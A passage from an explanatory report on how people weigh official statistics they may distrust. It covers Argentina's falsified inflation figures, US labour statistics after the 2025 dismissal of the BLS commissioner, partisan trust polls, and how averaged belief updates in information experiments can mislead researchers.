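The official 10% had some effect that does not show in the average estimate. People who heard it gave estimates that were closer together than the control group's, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points instead of 15.9. They were also more confident in their answers, averaging 3.46 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.29 in the control group. No other message produced a higher average confidence. Hearing the expected figure may have reassured people that their view of inflation was right. Those who heard an official 30%, which few can have expected, were no more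 confident than the control group.

### Other explanations for the 10-point difference

Some of the reaction to the messages was probably not learning. Ricardo Reis, who also commented on the paper, notes that anchoring could have pulled answers towards the number in the message, and that people may repeat a number to please an interviewer. Cavallo and colleagues accept this and cite their earlier finding that only about half of the reaction in similar experiments was genuine learning. Part of the gap between the official 10% and 30% groups may therefore come from anchoring, which weakens the evidence that people used the official figures.

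But anchoring can't explain why the source mattered, just as it couldn't in Denmark. It should also have pulled down the answers of the group given an official 10%, which makes it more impressive that they matched those of the group given an unofficial 20%. Either anchoring was weak or people had corrected the official figure by more than 10 points.

Reis also points out that failing to reject a 10-point correction does not prove it. He suggests that people might multiply the official rate rather than add to it, or leave it uncorrected and consider it less precise.

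The averages count against both alternatives. An official 10% had the same effect as an unofficial 20%, as it would have if people had doubled official rates. But people who heard an official 20% would then have read it as 40% and given much higher estimates than people who heard an unofficial 30%. Their estimates were in fact slightly lower.

The idea that people simply give the official rate less weight explains the results even less well. Someone who believes inflation is 28% and pays little attention to INDEC should barely react to an official rate of 30%. Yet that rate raised the average estimate by 13.8 points, about twice as much as the same figure from an unofficial source. An official rate of 20% should have lowered estimates if it had any effect, but it raised them by more than 5 points.

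The size of the correction is less certain. Linear interpolation between the averages for the unofficial messages suggests that an official 10% had the same effect as an unofficial 18.7%, and an official 20% the same effect as an unofficial 28%. That implies corrections of 8.7 and 8 percentage points, but sampling error could easily change either by several points.

The official messages also came from different indicators. The 10% was the annual rise in the CPI, the 20% was the rise in the GDP deflator, which measures the prices of everything the economy produces, and the 30% was wage growth. The three unofficial figures came from different organisations, and the 10% was from a think tank close to the government. Cavallo and colleagues designed the experiment this way to avoid lying to anyone, and they explained the sources at the end of the survey.

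Nagel argues that the experiment was nonetheless deceptive. Most people would have assumed that an official inflation rate meant the CPI, and the researchers' interpretation depends on this assumption. Someone who believed INDEC had suddenly raised its CPI figure from 10% to 30% might well have thought inflation was out of control, while someone who guessed that the 30% referred to wages would have learned much less about prices. The average of 42.1% probably reflects both reactions, and the group's low confidence suggests that the message puzzled some people. This problem affects the official 10% least, since it really was the CPI rate.

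The people in the sample were unusually well placed to correct official figures. About 61% had completed college or other higher education, compared with 16% of Argentine adults, and 68% lived in greater Buenos Aires, compared with 36%. Only 24% said they had voted for President Cristina Kirchner in 2011, though she won 54% of the vote, and her supporters may have trusted INDEC more. Cavallo and colleagues report similar results after reweighting the sample to match the population, but reweighting can't correct for an interest in economic news that led people to join an opinion panel.

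Other Argentines also seem to have known about the distortion. In the university's household survey of the general population, respondents' expectations followed the unofficial indices too. In the discussion of the paper, Carol Graham, who grew up in Latin America, recalled that even very poor people there understood inflation well because they had to live with it. Workers, for example, changed their wages into dollars on the day they were paid. Her account is evidence that people paid close attention to prices, but not that they corrected an official index.

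Another participant, Justin Wolfers, warned that most people's economic expectations are far from reasonable, and that the average might move in the right direction while individuals moved from one bad guess to another. The experiment supports him. Estimates in every group had a standard deviation of 14 to 19 points, which means that many people gave figures that no index supported, whatever they had just read.

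### Why low figures did not bring estimates down

The model does not easily explain why an official figure of 10% failed to lower people's estimates of inflation. If they started at about 28% and read the official 10% as 20%, their estimates should have fallen. An unofficial 20%, which needed no correction, did not lower them either. People may have already allowed for both figures because they were familiar. But an unofficial 10% was unfamiliar, and it lowered the average estimate by only 1.9 points, while an unofficial 30%, which was much closer to what people already believed, raised it by 6.5 points.

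High figures had more influence than low ones, whether they were official or unofficial. Raising the unofficial figure from 10% to 20% added 2.5 percentage points to the average estimate, while raising it from 20% to 30% added 5.9. For official figures, the two steps added 5.0 and 8.5 points. Cavallo and colleagues conclude that people were nearly twice as responsive to news of higher inflation as to news of lower inflation. The evidence is not very strong, because the difference between the two steps was significant only at the 10% level for each source.

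This asymmetry could also explain why an unofficial figure of 30% raised the average to 34.8%, above the figure itself. In the model, no one person's belief moves past the figure she hears, but the average can. Suppose one person believes inflation is 16% and another believes it is 40%, for an average of 28%, and both hear 30%. If the first adopts the figure and the second ignores it because it is lower than her own estimate, their average rises to 35%.

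Household expectations showed a similar pattern outside the experiment. Between September 2008 and July 2009, during the global financial crisis, the unofficial inflation rate fell by 13 points, but the median expectation fell by only 7. From December 2012 to July 2013 the unofficial rate fell by 5 points, while expectations rose by 1.

Cavallo and colleagues suspect that the falsification itself caused the asymmetry, though other explanations are possible. Argentines knew that the government wanted them to believe inflation was low, so a low figure might be propaganda even if a private organisation published it. A high figure was against the government's interest and therefore easier to believe, like good economic news from the Danish opposition. If this is right, the asymmetry should reverse in a country whose government wants people to think inflation is high. Nobody ran the experiment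 in Argentina before 2007, so we can't check whether the asymmetry already existed. But the researchers found no asymmetry when they gave people information about supermarket prices instead of inflation statistics, which fits their explanation.

Nagel suggests that the asymmetry would arise if people were certain that the government never overstated inflation. They would then take an official 30% to mean that true inflation was at least 30%. They would learn less from an official 10%, because the government might be hiding more inflation than usual. This explanation works well for official figures, but it would work for unofficial ones only if people suspected that those understated inflation too.

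Reis considers that possible, since Argentines may have learned to distrust every inflation figure. He also offers an explanation that doesn't involve distrust. Inflation reduces what people can buy, and losing income hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. A family that underestimates inflation may be unable to pay its bills, so it may prefer to guess too high. The people who favoured the higher of two pollution estimates may have been cautious for the same reason.

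In February 2013 the government greatly extended its price controls, which covered hundreds of supermarket products, and inflation fell as a result. The annual rate measured by PriceStats went from 25.8% in January to 17.7% in May, but expectations for the following year stayed near 30%. People probably doubted that the fall would last because it came from the controls, and anyone who expected the controls to end was right not to lower their forecast much.

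People also failed to notice which prices the government had controlled. Cavallo and colleagues had interviewers stop customers outside four branches of a large supermarket chain, scan their receipts and ask what the same products had cost a year earlier. Controlled prices had risen by 1.9% on average and other prices by 21.7%, but customers remembered similar increases for both. They also greatly exaggerated the changes. Reis notes that fewer than 5% of the prices had changed by more than 60%, while over 40% of the answers implied a change of that size. Nagel cautions that someone who can't recall the old price of a particular product might still have noticed that prices in general were rising more slowly.

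Going by these customers, Argentines seem less sophisticated than the experiment suggests. But people who judge individual prices poorly could still correct an official rate, because that took only a simple rule that newspapers repeated for years.

### What made the correction possible

Argentines had strong reasons to follow inflation closely. It ran between 15% and 30%, and if a worker accepted a 10% pay rise because the official rate was 10%, but prices really rose by 20%, his wage would buy about 8% less than before. People could not write contracts in foreign currency or link them to inflation, so they had to estimate inflation whenever they negotiated a wage or signed a lease.

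Yet Reis finds it odd that such attentive people changed their estimates so much after reading a single sentence. If they had followed inflation closely for years, they should have had firm priors. Anchoring may explain part of the change, and surprise at an official rate of 20% or 30% may explain another part. People may also have known roughly how far apart the official and unofficial rates were without being sure of the true rate, especially since the unofficial indices ranged from 20% to 30% at the time.

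Argentines could not have known the size of the distortion without the rival indices, because they remembered past prices too poorly to work it out themselves. Nagel cites a study by Carrillo and Emran of a case in Ecuador, where people had no obvious reason for suspicion. A software error distorted the official inflation rate for several months, and people's expectations changed substantially with it. The Argentine government's attempts to silence private consultants therefore threatened public knowledge more than another year of false figures would have.

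The distortion also had to be fairly stable, though it was not always exactly 10 points. Cavallo found that he could imitate the official index best by taking a third of the online inflation rate. Under that rule, the government would report true inflation of 15% as 5%, and 30% as 10%. A person who always added 10 points to the official rate would be right in the first case and 10 points too low in the second, but still much closer to the truth than someone who believed the official rate.

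The official rate was worth correcting because it still contained information. Argentina's official rate followed online inflation more closely from month to month than the official rates in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela did. But no simple correction could recover price changes that the government had removed completely. In March 2008 farmers went on strike over an export tax and blocked roads, and the online cost of a basic basket of food jumped. The official cost of the same basket hardly changed, so a person who added her usual 10 points to the official rate would have missed the shortage.

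Even where people corrected the average well, the falsification may have left them less certain about inflation. Nagel cites Drenik and Perez's finding that prices in Argentina became 13% more dispersed afterwards. Businesses unsure of the general inflation rate may rely more on their own guesses and set prices that differ more. Joe Beaulieu, another participant in the discussion, replied that inflation had also risen sharply, and that higher inflation tends to spread prices out by itself.

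A habit of correcting a statistic can mislead people once the distortion changes. In January 2014 the government introduced a new index that at first showed monthly inflation similar to the unofficial estimates, but the two diverged again within a few months. Anyone who still applied the old correction would briefly have overestimated inflation. The government that took office in December 2015 suspended the index, but an honest figure would seem too low to people who still added 10 points.

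Adjusting the official inflation rate upwards worked for Argentines, but people may also do it when the rate has not been falsified. Most experts consider American inflation statistics unbiased, yet 32% of Americans in an earlier survey by Cavallo and colleagues did not trust them. They expected inflation of 6.4% on average, compared with 4.2% among everyone else. The researchers think these respondents may have been adjusting the official rate upwards. The survey can't confirm this, because people who expect high inflation for other reasons may distrust a low official rate as a result.

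## United States, 2025–2026: labour statistics after the dismissal of their head

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's main figures on jobs and consumer prices, reported weak job growth. President Donald Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. He wrote on social media that the figures were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". He also accused her of faking jobs numbers before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris.

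In Argentina, rival indices showed that the official inflation rate was false, and by how much. Nobody has shown anything similar about American jobs figures. Americans therefore had to judge a risk of dishonesty instead of correcting for a known distortion, and Republicans and Democrats judged that risk very differently.

### Why the jobs figures changed

The report put job growth in July at 73,000, about half of a typical month's growth according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It also cut the estimates for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000 jobs.

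Brookings' *Restoring trust in economic statistics* explains that the BLS revises its jobs figures because employers have three months to answer its monthly payroll survey, and the first estimate comes out before all of them have replied. According to the Cato Institute, 30–40% of businesses reply a month or two late, and many of these are small. If small firms are doing worse than large ones, the first estimate will be too high. The share of employers who respond at all fell from 60% to 43% in a decade. Sampling error alone can move a month's figure by 136,000 in either direction, so July's reported gain of 73,000 jobs was compatible with anything from a loss of 63,000 to a gain of 209,000.

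A revision of 258,000 was large but not unprecedented. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, rank it 28th among 482 reports since 1985, so about one report in 17 had a revision at least that large. The average revision was about 79,000.

Bloom and colleagues note that the Trump administration has never presented evidence of manipulation. The commissioner also had little opportunity to manipulate the estimates. She had no role in producing them and saw them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025). Many of the bureau's nearly 2,000 employees handle the survey data, and they would have had to take part in any manipulation or fail to notice it.

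The order of events also counts against the accusation. Trump and his supporters had cited the first estimates for May and June as proof that his tariffs were harmless. Someone who wanted to embarrass him could have published low figures from the start. A suspicious reader might answer that one huge revision attracts more attention than two weak months, but that is a guess about motives. Even Brett Matsumoto, the economist Trump later chose to run the bureau, told senators that he did not believe the data were fake. He thought "technical reasons" could explain the large revisions, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump nominee to head Bureau of Labor Statistics does not believe data* (2026).

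The administration also made a more plausible complaint. In a statement included in NOTUS's *‘You Will Mislead People’*, a Labor Department official objected to learning about the bureau's problems from the media instead of from the commissioner. The bureau's response rates show that it did have problems, but these concern the precision of its figures, not its honesty.

### The bureau a year later

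Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy commissioner ran the bureau in the meantime. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto, who had joined the bureau in 2015, as commissioner by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*), and he took office four days later.

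During that year the bureau kept publishing figures that were bad for the president, including job losses in several months. On the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation it announced the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Because these figures went against the government's interest, they are fairly good evidence that nobody was dictating the numbers. They don't rule out smaller interference, because an agency that slightly improved every bad figure would still report some losses.

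The evidence that quality has suffered is much stronger. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 stopped the bureau from collecting October's unemployment data so, for the first time in its history, it did not publish a monthly unemployment rate. It could not publish monthly inflation rates for October or November either. Lack of money had already led it to shrink the sample for the consumer price index and drop about 350 producer price indices. At the beginning of 2026 more than a third of its senior posts were vacant.

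A November 2026 update in the American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* reports that response rates to federal household surveys also fell, by 0.7 percentage points a year from 2000 to 2013 and by 2.5 points a year over the next decade. People who refuse may differ from those who answer, so an American who gives statistics based on these surveys less weight than in 2013 is partly right, even if everyone at the bureau is honest.

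Interference could also become easier if statisticians lose their job protections. The administration plans to remove these protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, mostly people who work on policy. Erica Groshen, who headed the bureau from 2013 to 2017 and is one of Bloom's co-authors, told Mutikani that she feared the plan would extend to statisticians. Matsumoto has promised that career staff will approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau will announce changes in advance.

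### Republicans and Democrats change places

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago research institute NORC, surveyed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August 2026 for *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). The survey had funding from USAFacts, a non-partisan organisation that publishes government data. One question listed various sources, including "Federal government agencies", and asked "how much do you trust information from them about the government?" The table gives the share who answered "a great deal", "quite a bit" or "a moderate amount".

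| At least moderate trust in federal agencies' information | 2020 (Trump president) | 2024 (Biden president) | 2026 (Trump president) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |
| All adults | 50% | 48% | 44% |

Trust fell by only 4 points nationally between 2024 and 2026, about the poll's margin of error, but it rose by 23 points among Republicans and fell by 31 among Democrats. AP-NORC's summary slide mistakenly describes the party figures as the share with "a great deal or quite a bit" of trust. Republicans became less distrustful, but the share with that much trust barely changed, from 8% to 9%. Among Democrats, it fell from 30% to 12%.

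This question covers everything that agencies tell the public, from health advice to press statements, so it is only a rough guide to trust in statistics. Another question was about trust in federal government information on particular topics. For jobs and unemployment, the share of all adults with a great deal or quite a bit of trust fell from 25% in 2024 to 15% in 2026.

In a YouGov survey that ran from 17 February to 1 March 2026, 67% of Republicans completely or somewhat trusted "the data reported about the economy by the federal government", compared with 22% of Democrats. But a March 2026 poll by SSRS (2026) found almost no difference between the parties. It asked whether people tended to trust "federal statistics", such as the unemployment rate, the population count and obesity statistics, and 53% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats said they did.

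Gaps of 45 points and 3 points, measured within about a month of each other, can't both describe what the parties think of the unemployment rate. The companies recruited their samples differently and offered different answer options, but the wording of the questions is probably the main reason the gaps differ. "Reported by the federal government" may make people think of the president, while a population count sounds like the work of civil servants. Some Democrats may also distinguish between the president and civil servants, like the Britons who trust official figures but not the ministers who quote them. A researcher who used the YouGov answers to predict how much weight Democrats give a jobs report could be badly wrong.

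NORC has also asked about federal statistics directly, for the American Statistical Association. It asked whether people agreed or disagreed that "Statistics provided by federal agencies are generally accurate", and whether they "tend to trust federal statistics or tend not to trust them". The association's *Federal Data Use and Perspectives on Federal Statistics* (2025) gives the results for the months around the dismissal. The interviews took place late in each month.

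| 2025 | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that statistics are generally accurate, all adults | 40% | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| – Democrats | 50% | 49% | 48% | 41% |
| – Independents | 30% | 21% | 27% | 25% |
| – Republicans | 31% | 31% | 34% | 26% |
| Tend to trust federal statistics, all adults | 57% | not asked | 55% | 52% |
| – Democrats | 69% | not asked | 65% | 63% |
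| – Independents | 46% | not asked | 40% | 39% |
| – Republicans | 47% | not asked | 53% | 46% |

The August interviews began almost three weeks after the dismissal, but belief in the figures' accuracy was no lower than in July. It fell in September, by about as much among Republicans as among Democrats. The 8-point decline in this belief from June to September was statistically significant, but the 5-point decline in trust was not. In September 2026, 51% tended to trust federal statistics, compared with a revised estimate of 55% for June 2025.

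Over the four months, only 16% disagreed that the statistics were accurate, while 32% agreed and 47% neither agreed nor disagreed. Many of the 47% have probably never thought about the question. Among people who used federal data at least quarterly, 64% considered the statistics accurate.

### Party loyalty or a changed risk

The simplest explanation for the AP-NORC reversal is that people trust information more when their own party runs the government. General trust in government follows the same pattern. The Marquette Law School Poll found that while Joe Biden was president, 31% of Democrats trusted the federal government all or most of the time, compared with 12% of Republicans.

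Loyalty explains the Republican answers very well. Republicans' trust was 48% under Trump, 26% under Biden and 49% under Trump again, although the federal statistical agencies had lost staff and missed releases by 2026. The share of Republicans who thought the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence over federal information also rose, from 45% in 2024 to 55%. Different Republicans may have given the two answers, but as a group they came to trust the information more while considering it more political.

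Partisanship explains the Democratic answers less well. Trust among Democrats fell from 56% in 2020 to 41% in 2026, although the president was the same in both years. If about a third of each sample were Democrats, chance could produce a difference of roughly 10 points between the two polls, so a fall of 15 probably reflects a real change. Partisanship may have become stronger, but Democrats may also have responded to a greater risk of interference. When a president dismisses a statistician over a weak number, her successors have a reason to avoid weak numbers, even if nobody has altered one yet.

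The two parties could have moved in opposite directions by the same reasoning. Suppose two voters agree that replacing McEntarfer gives an 80% chance of honest figures if she was slanting them, and a 70% chance if she was honest. One voter thought it 60% likely that she was slanting them, so this voter's confidence in the figures rises from 40% to 76% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7). The other thought it only 5% likely, so this voter's confidence falls from 95% to about 70%.

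These voters learn from McEntarfer's dismissal in the same way but start with different beliefs about her, and whether each is being reasonable depends on that starting belief. The first voter's 60% is based on little more than the president's word, while the second's 5% fits what is known about how the bureau produces its figures.

The timing of the change could help to separate loyalty from a response to risk. Loyalty should have changed people's answers soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, whereas the dismissal could have done so only from August. The AP-NORC polls were two years apart, so they cannot separate the two, but YouGov's polls are more useful. In March 2025, about seven weeks into Trump's term, 54% of Democrats still trusted federal economic data. That share fell to 22% over the following year. In the same March survey, YouGov's *Trust in Government Statistics*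 (2025), 43% of Democrats and only 28% of Republicans thought that all or most government statistics were reliable.

So a change of president alone was not enough to produce the reversal immediately. But mass layoffs of federal workers and the shutdown also happened that year, and NORC's monthly figures show no sudden drop after the dismissal. Some people may also have taken a few months to start thinking of the government's statistics as Trump's.

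If people were reacting to the dismissal, trust should have fallen most for labour statistics. In the AP-NORC polls, strong trust in information about jobs fell by 10 points, but it fell by the same amount for health care and abortion and by 9 for the environment and the federal budget. This suggests a general loss of trust, which could still be reasonable because the administration intervened in other fields too. The Associated Press' *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026) mentions changes to vaccine recommendations and the withdrawal of a scientific finding on climate change. Vaccines were the one topic without a substantial partisan divide, with about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents expressing little or no trust in information about them.

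Independents are a useful comparison because they have no party to be loyal to. The share of them who tended to trust federal statistics fell from 47% to 39% in the SSRS polls between June 2025 and March 2026, but their trust in federal agencies' information rose slightly in the AP-NORC polls, from 37% to 41%. The SSRS question is closer to the subject, so the fall is modest evidence that something besides party loyalty reduced trust.

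An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers could tell half the participants that career staff calculate the jobs figures and that the commissioner sees them only shortly before release. People worried about interference should then give the next figure more weight, while people expressing loyalty would have no reason to. The researchers could also vary whether the figure is good or bad for the president. Democrats' reactions would reveal little, since both loyal and wary Democrats would find a bad figure more believable. Republicans who judge by the evidence should find the bad figure at least as credible as the good one, but loyal Republicans would find the good one more credible.

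People who suspect that official figures are slanted still have to decide by how much. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 62% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans said that the government underestimates the unemployment rate. Some of them may have meant that the official definition leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Those who suspect falsification could adjust the rate upwards, as Argentines did with inflation, but they have had no rival measure to show how large the adjustment should be. Private companies such as ADP publish employment estimates, but the Cato Institute points out that private data often depend partly on official statistics.

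### From newspaper articles to $25 per dollar

Bloom and colleagues tried to estimate the economic cost of the trust lost through the dismissal. In an event study, they compared the Economic Policy Uncertainty Index just before and just after the dismissal, then converted the rise into lost output. The index measures the share of newspaper articles that contain terms related to uncertainty about economic policy.

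| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the weeks before and after the dismissal began | 378.0 − 251.2 | 126.8 points |
| Remove the effect of the job revisions | 126.8 − 8.4 | 118.4 points |
| Keep the share due to the dismissal | 118.4 × 47/253 | 22.0 points |
| Convert the rise to lost output | 22.0/90 × 1.1% × $31.1 trillion | $84 billion |
| Allow for a rise of one week, not a month | $84 billion × 12/52 | $19 billion |
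| Divide by the bureau's yearly budget | $19 billion / $704 million | about $27 |

Bloom and colleagues round the last result to "about $25" of benefit for every $1 the government spends on the bureau.

Comparing the two weeks assumes that uncertainty would otherwise have stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues kept the period short to avoid swings caused by trade policy in July and a controversy at the Federal Reserve later in August. The second step, which uses the past relationship between the size of job revisions and the index, removes only 7% of the rise, so an error there would probably matter little.

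The third step matters much more. News searches for the week after the dismissal found 253 articles that mentioned uncertainty, 47 of which also mentioned McEntarfer or the BLS. Bloom and colleagues therefore attribute 18.6% (47/253) of the remaining rise to the dismissal. This assumes that each article represents an equal amount of uncertainty. The 47 also include articles that mentioned the bureau only because they were about the weak jobs report.

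For an upper bound, they compared news coverage of McEntarfer with coverage of Adriana Kugler, a Federal Reserve governor who had announced her resignation the same afternoon. They found 400 articles that mentioned McEntarfer and 168 that mentioned Kugler, which would attribute 70% of the rise to the dismissal. The estimated loss is then $73 billion, or about $104 for every dollar of the budget. This is almost four times the estimate based on the other news search.

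Bloom and colleagues convert uncertainty into lost output using an earlier estimate by Baker, Bloom and Davis that a 90-point rise in the monthly index reduces industrial production by 1.1% and employment by 0.35%. They apply the 1.1% to the whole economy, although factory output usually fluctuates more than services. If output fell only in proportion to employment, the loss would be about $6 billion, or $9 per dollar. They also assume that a week of higher uncertainty does 12/52 as much harm as a month of it. If the uncertainty lasted longer than the headlines, as they think it may have, the loss would be greater.

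The last ratio only compares the estimated loss with the cost of running the agency. It does not mean that another dollar for the bureau would produce $25 worth of trust, since the dismissal damaged trust without cutting the budget.

None of these steps measures anyone's trust in a statistic. A newspaper can report uncertainty while its readers still believe the unemployment rate, and NORC found little change in trust that August. Investors might also fully accept this month's figure but worry about next year's. The study estimates a cost of doubt without observing anyone's ξ, the term in the updating rule.

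### An experiment on the dismissal

Liang (2025), in *Perceived Government Statistics Reliability and Economic Expectations*, registered a plan to recruit 200 people for an experiment on whether news of the dismissal changes economic forecasts. In the plan, 160 people would read about the dismissal and the nomination of a critic of the bureau, and the other 40 would read about a routine decision to discontinue some price indices. Everyone would make forecasts before and after reading, and could earn more if their forecasts were accurate.

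The most useful forecasts concern job growth in August 2025. Participants would predict the bureau's first figure and the figure after a later update using the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a much fuller count of jobs. Someone who expects the new leadership to inflate the first figure should predict a larger gap between the two after reading about the dismissal. Participants would also estimate the chance that share prices rise within 30 minutes of a surprisingly good or bad jobs figure. If they think investors have stopped believing the bureau, they should expect the surprise to affect prices less.

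The design has weaknesses. The dismissal had been front-page news a month earlier, so many participants had probably already taken it into account, in which case the experiment understates the dismissal's effect. Asking for the same forecasts twice may also lead people to repeat their first answers, as the residents of Fortaleza may have done. The comparison group was also small, at 40 people.

Liang planned to finish the trial by 30 December 2025. Its registry entry still listed no results or paper in April 2026, and neither Liang nor anyone running a similar experiment appears to have published findings since.

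## What goes wrong when everyone is assumed to trust a statistic equally

An information experiment usually shows the same sentence to everyone in a treatment group, and a public campaign prints the same number on every poster. But people may trust that number to different degrees. One woman may count the health ministry's 2% as 180 observations while her neighbour counts it as 5. Assuming that both received the same evidence means giving them the same ξ in the updating rule, which ignores this difference.

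Researchers usually make this assumption through what they leave out of a study, and few would defend it if asked. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021) note in *Designing Information Provision Experiments* that most such experiments in developing countries measure what people do after receiving information but not what they believe. If people read that their water is contaminated and keep drinking it, researchers cannot tell whether they disbelieved the message or had nothing else to drink. Other studies measure beliefs but report only an average.

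### The same average from different people

In Fortaleza, where about 95% of residents kept their estimates, the average weight they gave the official homicide rate was about 0.05. The average would also have been 0.05 if every resident had moved a twentieth of the way to the official rate. Two hypothetical towns of 1,000 people, Ashby and Milton, illustrate why the difference matters. Everyone in both towns puts the yearly risk of a disease at 10%, and the ministry then announces that it is 2%. In Ashby everyone gives the ministry's figure a weight of 0.05, while in Milton 50 people adopt it and 950 ignore it.

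| | Ashby | Milton |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief after the announcement | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| People who stop buying a test, if it seems worth buying above a risk of 5% | 0 | 50 |
| People who stop buying a test, if it seems worth buying above a risk of 9.8% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Average belief after 19 independent reports of 2% | 6.0% | 9.6% |

A researcher who knew only the average belief could not predict how many tests either town would buy. The ministry would also need a different policy in each town. Ashby's residents give each report a nineteenth of the weight they give their own belief, so 19 reports with fresh data would move them halfway to 2%. More reports would achieve nothing in Milton, where the ministry would do better to find out why 950 people ignored the first one.

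Averages can also mislead researchers who study how beliefs affect behaviour. These researchers often give people a figure, then divide the resulting change in behaviour by the change in belief. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023) shows that this calculation weights people by how much the figure changed their beliefs, so people whose beliefs didn't change get no weight.

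This assumption can distort the estimated effect of beliefs on behavior when some people act on their beliefs more than others. A homeowner whose decision to refinance depends on future house prices has good reason to study them beforehand, so she will have a firm prior and revise it little when a researcher gives her a forecast. Suppose half of a sample resembles her and gives the forecast a weight of 0.2, changing their spending by $300 for each point of revision. The other half give it a weight of 0.8 and change their spending by $100 per point. If everyone starts equally far from the forecast, the average effect is $200 per point, but the usual calculation gives 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100, or $140.

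Balla-Elliott reanalysed six recent studies with a method that first estimates how the effect of a belief varies with the size of the revision. In five of them the average effect was larger than the usual estimate, and in two it was more than twice as large. The Danish unemployment experiment fits this pattern. When the separate estimates for sophisticated and unsophisticated voters are weighted by group size, a one-point fall in expected unemployment raises support for the government by about 4.1 points, compared with 3.5 in the overall estimate. However, researchers have no way to observe what people who never revised their beliefs would have done with different ones.

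### When the most mistaken people trust the figure least

In the survey by Cavallo and colleagues, the 32% of Americans who distrusted official inflation statistics expected about 50% more inflation than the others did. If such people also give the official rate less weight, a campaign to publicize that rate will have the least influence on those whose expectations are furthest from it.

The table shows an example with 1,000 people. The starting expectations come from the survey, but the weights and the official rate of 2% are invented. Suppose inflation also turns out to be 2%.

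| | 680 who trust the statistics | 320 who distrust them | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation before the campaign | 4.2% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Weight given to the official 2% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Expected inflation after the campaign | 2.4% | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| Remaining error, in percentage points | 0.4 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The campaign cuts the average error from 2.9 points to 1.6, which a government could reasonably call a success, but it also widens the gap between the two groups from 2.2 points to 3.5. The distrustful third now account for about 81% of the remaining error, up from 48%. If the government had assumed that everyone gave the figure the average weight of 0.58, it would have expected the distrustful group to come down to 3.9% instead of 6.0%. It would also have predicted an overall average of 3.2%, which is too low, because the people whose beliefs started furthest from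 the figure moved least.

The distrustful group would have very little influence on the results of research into the effects of inflation expectations. If an experiment gave half the participants an inflation rate of 2% and the other half 4%, the distrustful third would contribute less than 6% of the result in the calculation that Balla-Elliott criticises.

The survey didn't measure anyone's response to a new figure, so the weight of 0.1 could be wrong. Some of the distrustful Americans may have been correcting the official rate, as Argentines did. Someone who adds 4 points reads an official rate of 2% as 6%. Even if she gives this corrected figure a weight of 0.8, her expectation falls only from 6.4% to 6.1%. Repeating the official rate to her would then be pointless, and she would need evidence that the government does not falsify it.

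An experiment on environmental risks in Italy gives some evidence that the most mistaken people can be the hardest to persuade. In *The impact of environmental risk information on beliefs and home insurance decisions*, Burro, Castagnetti and colleagues (2026) told 150 people that over 80% of the country's residential buildings faced a medium-to-high risk from earthquakes, landslides, floods or coastal erosion. People had first estimated 319 homes in 1,000 on average, and they raised this by 156, about a third of the way to the official figure. Those whose first estimate was between 51 and 250 raised it the most. Those who started at 50 or below raised theirs less, even though they were further from the official figure.

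A different messenger may help, though perhaps only with some people. Haaland and colleagues describe a study by Alsan and Eichmeyer in which people heard about the benefits of flu vaccination from someone of their own race or another race. Black respondents rated the speaker and the message more highly when the speaker shared their race, but other respondents did not. An average over all respondents would have understated the effect on Black respondents.

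### Distrust, firm beliefs and poor reasoning

A researcher who knows only the prior, the posterior and the figure cannot tell the distrustful woman in the first example from the nurse, since both gave the figure a weight of 0.2. The weight w determines only the ratio of ξ to γ, which equals w/(1 − w). Asking more people the same questions would not help, since each person adds one known weight but two unknowns, ξ and γ.

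The researcher could tell the two apart by asking how sure each woman was beforehand. If a prior is a beta distribution, its standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p)/(γ + 1). With a best guess of 10%, this is 6.5 percentage points for the distrustful woman, whose γ was 20, and 1.1 for the nurse, whose γ was 720. The distrustful woman should therefore give a much wider range if asked for one. Once the researcher knows γ, she can calculate ξ from the ratio and compare it with the 180 observations that the margin of error justifies.

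Many people find probabilities difficult, so Haaland and colleagues suggest at least asking how confident people are in their first answer. They caution that comparisons between confident and unconfident people are only suggestive, because the two groups differ in other ways. Confident people may also be more suspicious of the government, for example. A narrow range shows only that a person thinks she knows a lot. She may trust the ministry completely and still reason badly because her confidence is misplaced.

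A low ξ has several possible causes too. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that most of the data on why people reject evidence on climate change fit two explanations equally well. People may want to keep their existing beliefs, which is the popular theory, or they may want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. In one study the paper discusses, a message about the scientific consensus persuaded Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans that people cause climate change, but it didn't move knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have been protecting a belief, or they may have had little confidence in climate scientists.

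The right response depends on why a person discounts the statistic. If she wants to be accurate, she might accept the same finding from a source she respects, but if she is protecting her belief, she would find fault with that source too.

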